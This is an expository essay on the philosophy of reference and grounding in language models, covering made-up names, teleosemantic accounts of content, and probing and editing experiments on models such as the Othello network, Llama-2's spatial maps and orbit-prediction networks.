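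In the actual exchange, the name's reference could plausibly come from the user, who presumably wanted it to refer to whoever the text described. Lederman and Mahowald therefore imagine feeding a model random prompts, one of which happens to match theirs. If the model gave the same answer, they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. A bibliotechnist can reply that the random prompt is a meaningless string on Lederman and Mahowald's own account, so it isn't clear why a name made up in response to it must refer to anyone. A more ordinary case is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone tells a language agent to repair a program, and the agent finds a fault that appears only on Tuesdays, names it "Gerald" and uses the name in its later notes. The user only wanted a working program and may never read the notes.

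The remaining candidate for settling what the name refers to is the reader. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, extend externalism to AI systems. As Lederman and Mahowald describe the account, the right way to assign meanings to a system's output is the one that maximises what an interpreter can come to know. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that a reader can make a name refer to someone just by wishing it. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, a reader can learn several facts about him. If it refers to Napoleon, who died in exile, the sentence about the execution is false and teaches the reader nothing.

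Lederman and Mahowald consider this the best option for a bibliotechnist who thinks that made-up names refer. It can also explain why a sentence formed by the wind means nothing, since the wind is too random to be a source of knowledge even when the sentence gives Shakespeare's birth year correctly. They object that a frog could evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the word "rain". An English speaker could learn the next day's weather from the frog, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

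The frog is a counterexample if the account is meant to explain which sounds and marks have linguistic meaning. It is a weaker one if the account is only meant to determine which meaning something has when it already belongs to a language. The frog's croak has no history in English, whereas nearly every word around "Marion Starlight" does. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the account needs more work, not that they have refuted it. In 2025 work that Stone and Stojnić discuss, Cappelen and Dever go further and call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Such an agent would not need to rely on anyone else's intentions.

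### Did the model mean Robespierre?

One simple solution is that the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre, so the standard theory of naming applies to it as it does to people. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that made-up names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as understood by interpretationists, who hold that a system has such states if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They note that on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs and desires too, so the conclusion is more modest than it may sound. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain how a name can be introduced without an intention, or deny that the made-up names refer.

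Denying it is easier than one might expect, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this option. A bibliotechnist could treat "Marion Starlight" like a pronoun. The text would then mean that somebody wrote a famous pamphlet, that this person was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and so on. These words all have inherited meanings, and a player could still guess that the person is Robespierre. Similarly, a made-up name in the drawing could be short for "the circle on the left".

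However, the description doesn't fit only Robespierre. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined the same day he was. The preprint's longer quotation also describes the pamphlet as arguing for the rights of the third estate, and the best-known pamphlet of that kind was by Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who lived until 1836. If the name refers only to Robespierre, something besides the description must determine that.

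An intention to refer to a particular person could have settled whom "Marion Starlight" refers to, and there are ways to test for one. Lederman and Mahowald note in their preprint that a hypothesis about what the model intends should help predict its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight. Someone could restart the model many times from the same point in the conversation and ask whether the person was Saint-Just. Consistent denials, together with details that fit only Robespierre, would support the hypothesis that the model meant Robespierre. If the model agreed to Saint-Just in half of the runs and to Robespierre in the other half, there would be little reason to think it had meant either when it produced the name.

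Stone and Stojnić deny that reference requires an intention, even for people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats and would lose the point in a quiz. They argue that, similarly, the circumstances in which someone introduces a new name and the conventional rules for interpreting what that person says together fix what the name refers to. Suppose a friend draws a rooster and a frog and announces, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant it the other way round. Stone and Stojnić hold that "Ted" still names the rooster. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, which makes real chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

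This is convincing for the drawing, because "the rooster" picks out exactly one thing in it. Their version of the Marion Starlight game is less convincing. A friend has Paul Barras in mind, misremembers the history and says that Marion Starlight died in the Thermidorian Reaction, which Barras helped to lead. Stone and Stojnić still think the text is about Robespierre. But if the other player guessed Robespierre, the friend could answer "No, Barras", and the other player would naturally complain that the friend had got the facts about Barras wrong.

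Stone and Stojnić appeal to both the description and the situation that prompts someone to introduce a name. GPT-4's prompt mentioned no particular person, so whatever singled out Robespierre must have been inside the model. The best candidate is an internal state that the model acquired from text about him and that led it to produce those facts.

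## Can a model's internal states be about the world?

A researcher who looked inside GPT-4 for what links "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre would find only vectors, and a list of numbers has no obvious connection to a man who died in 1794. Neuroscientists face a similar puzzle, since a pattern of firing neurons has no obvious connection to him either. Philosophers have spent decades asking how a physical state can be about something, and some now apply their theories to language models.

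### A frog, a fly and a pellet

One influential theory, teleosemantics, holds that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) explains it with the example of a frog. When a fly passes, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue strikes. Frogs whose cells fired reliably at flies ate more than frogs whose cells fired at shadows, so they were more likely to survive and reproduce. Frogs have these cells today because the firing carried information about flies, which helped their ancestors eat.

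If the frog strikes at a passing metal pellet, we want to say that it has made a mistake. But if a state represented everything that reliably triggers it, the cells' firing would just mean "fly or pellet", and there would be no mistake. Teleosemantics explains the mistake by the cells' history. Pellets played no part in why frogs have these cells, so the cells' function is to detect flies, and this time they failed, whether or not anyone interprets the frog as mistaken. Similarly, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why animals have hearts.

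The theory also explains why most things that carry information don't represent anything. Tree rings carry accurate information about a tree's age, but that is not why trees have rings.

A well-known difficulty is that the frog's ancestors would have done just as well with cells that detect small dark moving things, since nearly all such things near a pond were food. If the cells' function is to detect those things, the frog made no mistake in striking at the pellet. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière call such worries misguided because they think theories of representation are scientific theories for explaining behaviour. That may be reasonable for frogs, but the difficulty is more pressing for language models, because what is true also usually coincides with what people write or approve of.

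### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's dictionary problem for vectors. A word's vector is less arbitrary than a Chinese character, because similar words have similar vectors. But it is still unclear how the vector for "dog" could be about dogs unless a reader interprets it that way. They distinguish five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
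|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Dog" and a dog |
| Sensorimotor | A word and a sensory or motor representation | "Dog" and a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Two people making sure they both mean dogs |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

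They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Linking "dog" to a stored image helps only if the image is already about dogs, and the same goes for a database. (They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them.)

The 2023 preprint supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of people carry brain implants from birth that record everything they see, hear and do. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to barking, fur and the movements of stroking. But like a language model, it would only have learned to continue a record of other people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system could have any amount of sensorimotor grounding and still lack referential grounding.

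This argument works against stored images but not against direct contact, because a working eye connects the frog to the fly itself rather than to another representation. According to Rhee, the published version recognises direct contact between sensors and the world as a second sense of sensorimotor grounding, but denies that referential grounding requires it. That claim depends on the rest of the paper's argument.

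They don't claim that language models understand anything. Havlík asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. It could still help explain how models work. Neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and scientists use this fact to explain how animals see. If a model had states that were about Robespierre, sceptics would also be wrong to think that nothing inside a model is about anything.

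### Two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière use conditions from teleosemantics to decide whether an internal state is about the world. The state must carry information about something in the world, and selection through evolution, learning or training must have given it the function of carrying that information. The system must also use the state because of the information it carries.

They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A model does the same through text written by people whose lives the world has shaped. Even word order can reflect some of the world's structure, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. They admit that this condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its causes.

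The second condition is harder to meet, because a base model's success in training depends only on predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is fine-tuning. Suppose human judges always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Fine-tuning on these preferences strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers. If one of these states helps because it carries information about where Vienna is, carrying that information becomes its function. When the model later places Vienna in Germany, it makes the same kind of mistake as the frog. Even frequent mistakes wouldn't show that the state represents nothing, since an animal that flees from many harmless shadows can still represent predators.

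However, judges can only reward what they believe to be true. Many people believe that Reno, Nevada, lies east of Los Angeles, although it lies further west. If the judges share this belief, training will favour states that put Reno in the wrong place. So the states' function could be to track where cities are, or to track what judges think. The frog's cells had the same ambiguity between flies and small dark things. Training with automatic checks seems to avoid part of the problem, because a faulty program fails its test whatever anybody thinks of it. But such checks cover only some subjects, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to areas where fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

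### Grindrod's objection and his alternative

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has intentionality, since base models were already impressive without fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about the world are separate matters, because many simple organisms have such states.

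The reply seems right, though it has the odd consequence that a state that barely changed during fine-tuning could go from being about nothing to being about Vienna. But biological functions can change this way too. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

Grindrod's own proposal concerns a model's outputs and draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains that a linguistic device has what Millikan calls a stabilizing function, which accounts for why people keep reproducing it. For example, people keep shouting "Fire!" because hearers then get out, which is what both speakers and hearers want. Grindrod argues that facts about linguistic practice can give a model's words meaning even if nothing gives its internal states content.

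This fits well with the idea that a model's words inherit their reference. But it helps less with made-up names like "Marion Starlight", which have no function in any existing practice. The model's internal states still seem to matter for these names.

### Can predicting text be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training on prediction alone can sometimes meet the second condition. There are many more ways to describe the world than there are states of it, so a network can store less by keeping track of the world than by memorising the descriptions. Suppose a body of text gives the distances between 100 towns. There are 4,950 pairs of towns, but a map needs only two numbers for each town, or 200 in all. Training would then favour something like a map, because it lets the network predict the distances from fewer numbers.

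They find this most plausible in narrow areas with strict rules, such as board games, where researchers have found internal states that track the board. They also think that examples in a prompt can give a model's states functions that last only while the model processes the prompt. In Patel and Pavlick's colour task, for instance, whether an answer was right depended on the colours themselves.

A critic could say that the map-like states represent patterns in text, not towns. Reynolds reports that Ruyant reached a similar conclusion in 2026, that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production. Teleosemanticists can answer that the frog's cells respond to light, but we still say they detect flies, because flies explain why the response was useful. Likewise, the positions of the towns explain why the map was useful. This answer works as long as the writers were mostly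 right about where the towns are. When most writers misplace Reno, a network predicts their sentences better by misplacing it too. It is then hard to say whether the network has made a mistake about Reno or correctly tracked what people write.

Because the account depends on history, it implies that two identical networks can differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a trained model. They accept that the untrained network's states would be about nothing, even though it would give the same answers, and that even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. Many people find it hard to believe that its states would be about nothing. The claim is also awkward for anyone who wants content to explain behaviour, because both networks produce "Vienna" by the same internal steps.

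### How the claim changed

The preprint's main claim was that certain models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have what they need for referential grounding. It gave learning from examples in a prompt as a second route and called the argument from prediction alone more speculative. By the revision of June 2025, the argument from prediction had become one of two main arguments, with support from experiments on models' internal states. The implant thought experiment had gone, along with a long discussion of how the structure of word vectors matches the structure of colours and space. (The preprint had already concluded that such a match is not enough.)

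Coelho Mollo and Millière broaden their claim in the published abstract, which doesn't mention fine-tuning and states only that language models can meet both conditions. But in a 2026 blog post about the paper, they still call fine-tuning their most straightforward case and describe the argument from prediction as more tentative.

### Cameras and robot arms

In every version, they conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. Their example of a model trained on images is CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. They doubt that this training gives CLIP's states functions that concern the world, because the only measure of success is a correct match.

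This doubt is hard to reconcile with their argument about predicting text. Detecting dogs helps a network match captions, just as tracking the positions of towns helps one predict sentences. If predicting text can select for states about towns, it is unclear why matching captions couldn't select for states about dogs.

The preprint makes a better case with SayCan, a system that attaches a language model to a robot. If someone asks for an apple, the model breaks the request into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and separate software moves the robot. The engineers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so nothing in the model changes if the robot drops the apple, and the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. The preprint also points out that the steps are goals, which someone achieves by changing the world to fit them, rather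 than statements, which are supposed to fit the world.

Newer systems learn perception and action together. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. In their view, some internal states persist in these systems because they help the robot choose movements that produce the right result. This gives the states a standard of correctness closer to the frog's. When training depends on whether the robot actually grasps the apple, a judge's mistake can't compensate for a state that puts the apple in the wrong place.

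SayCan supports the claim that a body isn't sufficient. The claim that images and bodies are unnecessary depends on the argument from fine-tuning, which Harnad and Cojocariu dispute.

### Harnad's thousand words

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) replied to the preprint, mostly by commenting on its abstract. In earlier work on dictionaries, he and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. But he insisted that people must ground those 1,000 directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things the words refer to. A blind person can learn a lot about colour from sighted people because she has other experiences in which to ground their words, but a language model has no such experiences.

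This weakens the comparison with uranium. Someone who reads about uranium already knows what metal is and what heaviness feels like. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept in their blog post that models differ substantially from living things because they depend entirely on people.

The difference would be decisive if words could get their content only from direct contact or from definitions, because a model's definitions would then be circular. But on the teleosemantic account, content comes from a causal chain and a history of selection. The chain runs from apples through the people who wrote about them to the model, so it isn't circular. Harnad wants words to mean something to the model itself, and he says he doesn't know what "intrinsic meaning" means. He and his opponents are therefore partly asking different questions. He would be ready to believe a robot understands its words if it could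 pass for human over a lifetime.

### Borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu, unlike Harnad, accepts much of teleosemantics for frogs but argues that it fails for language models. A frog's own survival depends on whether its detector works, whereas a language model's training depends on whether its text satisfies human raters. The raters have the knowledge of the world that makes their ratings useful, so he concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from them.

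He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, since they stop responding when it leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's numerical settings, because people who saw fires wrote about them, but those settings don't change when a fire starts or goes out.

In one of his examples, settlers take a language model to Mars. There, "outside" soon comes to mean a place that kills people, and "heavy" no longer applies to the same things. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars.

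Cojocariu is right that the model's connection to the world is borrowed, but that doesn't show that the model has no connection. Children also learn from teachers who judge their answers. He would reply that the children had already encountered dogs and fires. That reply depends on his view that grounding consists of an organism's felt encounters with its world. Someone who rejects that view needs another reason to deny that a borrowed function is real.

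The Mars case doesn't supply one. A friend on Earth who knew nothing about Mars might also write to the settlers and recommend fresh air. The advice would be terrible, but it would still be about air. Teleosemantics is supposed to allow for such mistakes, including the many that a frog makes in a room full of pellets. The model is also less isolated than Cojocariu suggests. When a user types that the kitchen is on fire, the model's states respond to a present fire through the user's report.

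### Would a thermostat qualify?

Two readers of the blog post thought the account is too broad. One pointed out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The other, Wojciech Kryszak, gave the example of a PID controller, which might keep a furnace at a set temperature by adjusting the power according to the current error, past errors and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the controller until it works well, so they select its internal states for guiding successful behaviour. Kryszak asked how this differs from fine-tuning a language model.

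A thermometer by itself doesn't qualify, because it doesn't use its reading for anything. A thermostat or a furnace controller is harder to exclude. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these devices have states about temperature, since they already think that very simple organisms have states about the world and that having such states isn't enough to have a mind.

But accepting this raises a problem, because Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine also has a state that its designers selected for detecting quarters. If design counts as selection, the state should still be about quarters in Panama, even though its new owners want it to detect balboas. If design doesn't count, we need to explain why training does, since developers train models for their own purposes. Nobody designs a model's internal states one by one, and training finds them by trial and error, much as evolution does.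 But Kryszak's engineers also use trial and error, so it seems more plausible that the difference is one of degree. The controller has one or two states that track a single quantity, whereas a language model may have a great many that it can combine to answer questions nobody foresaw.

### Profiles instead of hooks

Rhee thinks that the debate relies too much on the picture of a word hooking onto a thing. We can't observe this hook in other people. We judge that a speaker is referring to Paris because she can tell it apart from other cities, accept corrections, explain how it relates to France and hold a conversation about it. Rhee calls this a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses. On this view, a model has no memories or perceptions of Paris, but people's profiles have left traces in text, and training turns those traces into numerical relations.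 These relations are spread over many parts of the network, and the context determines which of them become active.

Rhee's proposal is a useful guide to what to look for inside a model, because it suggests that no single vector will stand for Paris. It also treats the relations among words as the means by which the world influences the model, a role that Coelho Mollo and Millière play down. But a profile alone doesn't explain why it is a profile of Paris, since Putnam's reshuffling would preserve all its internal relations. Rhee relies on the causal chain from the city through people and their texts to rule out such a reshuffling, and therefore claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference.

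Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could give a model internal states that track features of the world for which people have no concepts. Such a state might be about something we could not easily name.

### Noticing that the train has gone

Reynolds doesn't dispute any of these claims about reference, but argues that they leave out whether a system can discover that it is wrong. The sentence "This sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same meaning and truth conditions whether the figure comes from a calibrated instrument or from a text-only model that produces it because such numbers are typical of lab reports. But logs, standards and later checks can expose an error in the instrument's figure, while none of those checks played any part in producing the model's.

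Reynolds says that a system has corrective control if it has current and sufficiently independent ways to detect and repair new errors. A text-only model benefits from corrections that people made before they wrote its training text, but changes in the world after training can't affect it. Reynolds predicts that additions to a model will help with some tasks more than others. Access to records should help most when the model lacks the records it needs, and training on human preferences should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. If every addition helped equally with every task, that would count against the account. The distinction between inheriting corrections and having corrective control also describes the model on Mars better than Cojocariu's conclusion does, because the model can talk about air but can't find out that there is none to breathe.

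Corrective control belongs to what Reynolds calls an arrangement, which is a model together with its current prompts, tools, records and checkers. If the railway cancels the 7.10 to Vienna, a language agent's harness can store the notice and the model can then choose a later train, although the model could not have detected the cancellation alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such an agent has states that are about the train. Their candidates are the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, and the loop as it runs over time. They think different parts might acquire content from different histories. The stored notice is about the 7.10 because railway staff wrote it, while the model's vectors would be about trains because of the model's training. Reynolds's argument doesn't settle the question, because the part that has the content need not be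 the part that detects the error, just as a pilot can believe that she is off course but need instruments to find out.

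## What have experiments found inside models?

Researchers can record the numbers that make up a language model's internal states, change some of them, and let the model continue from there. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state is about a city only if it carries information about the city and training selected it for doing so. Experiments can at least test whether the information is there and whether the model uses it.

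### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's states carry information about where cities are. She runs thousands of city names through the model and records the vector for each. She then fits a probe, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum of the numbers x₁ to xₙ in the vector:

estimated longitude = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

She chooses the weights that bring the estimates closest to the true longitudes, then tests the probe on cities she left out. If it does well on those, the vectors carry information about longitude. This kind of probe is linear. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns but may also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the vectors.

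A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. A detective may be able to tell from the mud on a man's boots where he has been, even though the man doesn't use the mud to find his way home.

To test use, the researcher changes the state. She can push the vector h along the probe's direction d, or remove whatever part of h lies along d:

pushing: h′ = h + c·d
removing: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

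Here c sets how far she pushes, d has length one, and μ is an average state. If the model uses the information, its output should change in the way the new reading predicts. But a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that separates one language from another in a model's states, therefore compares each push with pushes of the same size in random directions.

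### A board the model never saw

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, but a list of moves contains only the names of squares.

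Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million such lists, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each playable square was a token with a random starting vector, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4. Before training, the move it rated most probable was illegal 93% of the time, and afterwards 0.01% of the time. It hadn't just memorised games, because a version trained without any games that opened on C5 still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

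Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of roughly 27% on an untrained network. (Even an untrained network's states retain some information about the moves, in scrambled form.) Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

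The researchers took an unfinished game and picked one disc, for example a white one on E6. They adjusted the network's state in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. In one illustrated case, the next layer changed the disc back, so they repeated the edit in each layer up to the last. If the edited board allowed nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the edit cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12.

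Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result, because the network can't have been matching these boards to games it had stored. Its predictions must depend on something that works like a board.

The linear probes failed partly because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network codes discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc switches with every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding a single vector in each layer could then change a disc's owner, and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe may therefore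 fail even when the network represents a fact, because the researchers looked for it in the wrong terms.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it must have used shortcuts as well. Edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors per case. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later retested the hypothesis on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision.

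The Othello experiments are very good evidence of information and use, but much weaker evidence of reference. A program generated the 20 million games without a physical board, so if the model's states are about a board at all, it is an abstract one. The same lists of moves would describe games on a mirror-image board with the squares renamed to match. The researchers chose one of these boards when they labelled the probe's training data, and an edit that works for one board works equally well for the other.

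### A map of the world in Llama

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tried the same approach on models trained on ordinary text. They ran names and headlines through the Llama-2 base models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average.

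| What the probe estimated | Items | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places around the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Position of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Year in which historical figures died | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a good objection to their own map. If the model stored only each place's country, a probe could still produce what looks like a world map by giving "in Japan" the longitude of Japan, "in Peru" the longitude of Peru, and so on. The geography would then be in the probe, which got it from the researchers. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they then measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true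 position than it put the place itself. Leaving out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%, where chance would be 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has something like a map.

Later work has made the map look less remarkable. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) fitted probes to static word vectors. Older software computes these vectors from how words are used, and a word's vector is the same in every sentence. The vectors also contain rough information about where places are, mostly by country and region. The similarity between an ordinary word's vector and a place name's vector can correlate with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although the word states no coordinate. People probably write "snow" more often near the names of northern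 towns, which could explain such a correlation.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a theory of why this happens. It proves that, in simple word-vector models, correlations between words are enough to arrange recurring times in a circle, historical dates along a curve and places on a curved sheet. It also finds the same shapes in larger language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such shapes directly. It fits curves and surfaces, rather than single straight directions, to the states of the smallest Llama-2 model, reusing Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 dated works and 17,381 American places.

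So a good probe result shows that a model has information about places, but not that it has worked out a map that goes beyond the statistics of its words. Those statistics contain information about the world because a town's location affects whether people write words like "snow" near its name.

Gurnee and Tegmark warned that decoding the map alone can't show whether models use it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues shifted a model's states along the directions for latitude and longitude. Shifting the state for a city such as Tokyo away from its supposed position made the model much worse at completing a sentence about which country the city is in. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) edited a model's states to move objects within a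 three-dimensional space that probes had found there, then asked the model where an object was. The answer matched the edited position 74.3% of the time.

These results are evidence that models use the representations, but only in the contexts the researchers tested. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) used a direction that makes a model more likely to answer "yes" in simple contexts. For questions about chakras, pushing the model's activations along this direction had opposite effects after a long conversation about chakras and with no conversation. A direction that works like longitude in a list of city names might also work differently in the middle of a novel.

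### Orbits without gravity

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a model that predicted planets' movements. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given a planet's earlier positions, the network predicted the next one almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the fact that they are ellipses, but Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

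F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a system that had learned how gravity works should need only a little new data to do this. They then used software to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they applied the same procedure to the predictions of a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

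They ran a similar test on Othello networks. They gave arbitrary labels to a few positions, always giving identical boards the same label, then fine-tuned the network on these labels and checked how it labeled other positions. A network that relied on the board would label identical boards the same way. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer (the type of network behind GPT) scored 0.70, the same as one with no Othello training. The trained network also tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves.

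This need not contradict the earlier Othello results, because the two tests measure different things. Li and colleagues tested whether a network used the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it would use the board when learning a new task from little data. The evidence on that second question is mixed. In another of their tests, networks had to learn which colour had more discs on the board, and the transformer trained on Othello got 96% right, compared with 75% for the one without that training.

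Vafa and colleagues also tested three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. For each system, they gave the chatbots 450 positions and the force at ten of them. Most of the chatbots' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers didn't tell the chatbots that the numbers were forces, and all three models are old by late 2026.

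The orbit network's failure also had more specific causes. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a token. The network started with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it only partly learned this in training. Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise in training to make it more stable, and varied how many earlier positions it received. When it received 100, linear probes could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it received only two, the probes could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less accurately.

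Newton's law needs only the last two positions, whereas fitting an ellipse needs more, so the amount of history seems to have determined which method the network learned. The network with the longer history also predicted better, so nothing in its training favoured Newton's law. However, Liu and colleagues only probed the states and didn't edit them, so they showed that the force could be read from the states but didn't show that the network used it.

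These results tell us little about reference, since Kepler could refer to Mars without knowing the law of gravity. The orbit experiments do show that excellent predictions are poor evidence that a model has the explanation a physicist would give. This is unsurprising on a theory that ties content to what training selects for, because Vafa and colleagues' training rewarded correct positions and never correct forces.

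### Words and their surroundings

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to study grounding more directly in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, by tracing how a model comes to use information about a situation when it predicts words. They found that this happens mostly in the middle layers, where attention heads gather what the input contains about the surroundings. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one place in the input to another. The researchers found the same mechanism in dialogue that included images, and in transformers and state-space models, a newer design. They didn't find it in one-directional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary.

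The contrast with LSTMs suggests that learning to predict words doesn't automatically produce this link, and that the network's design matters. Wu and colleagues' causal analysis is also evidence that the model uses the link. But the surroundings reach the model as part of its input, so the link they found connects a word to a representation of the situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer, as they did about stored images, that this representation must be about the situation before it can help connect the word to the world.

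### What comes to mind with "justice"

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared models with people on abstract words, which have no single thing to point at. Psychologists had asked people to list whatever came to mind for words like "justice" and had sorted the answers into types: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and mere word associations. Chlapanis and colleagues ran the same task ten times on each of 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each type, they measured whether the words that drew such answers from people also drew them from the model.

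| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free listing, first study | 293 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Free listing, second study | 235 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating on 14 scales | 751 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In the first study, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. Another AI model sorted most of the answers, but the correlations barely changed when two of the researchers sorted some by hand.

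The last row comes from a different task, in which the models rated how strongly a noun relates to things like colour, emotion or morality. Their ratings were much closer to people's, and larger models did better. So the models seem to have much of the relevant information, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this inside two Gemma 3 models, where certain features tracked the human ratings. In the smaller model, amplifying a feature linked to social life produced more social answers.

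The models' ratings were weakest for the senses. Chlapanis and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues, which used two large collections of human ratings, the Glasgow norms (5,500 words) and the Lancaster norms (40,000 words). In that comparison, models matched people well on features unrelated to the senses and movement, and less well on sensory and motor ones. This is roughly what Harnad would expect of systems that learned about smells from text. But Chlapanis and colleagues also found that the ability to handle images didn't close the gap in free listing.

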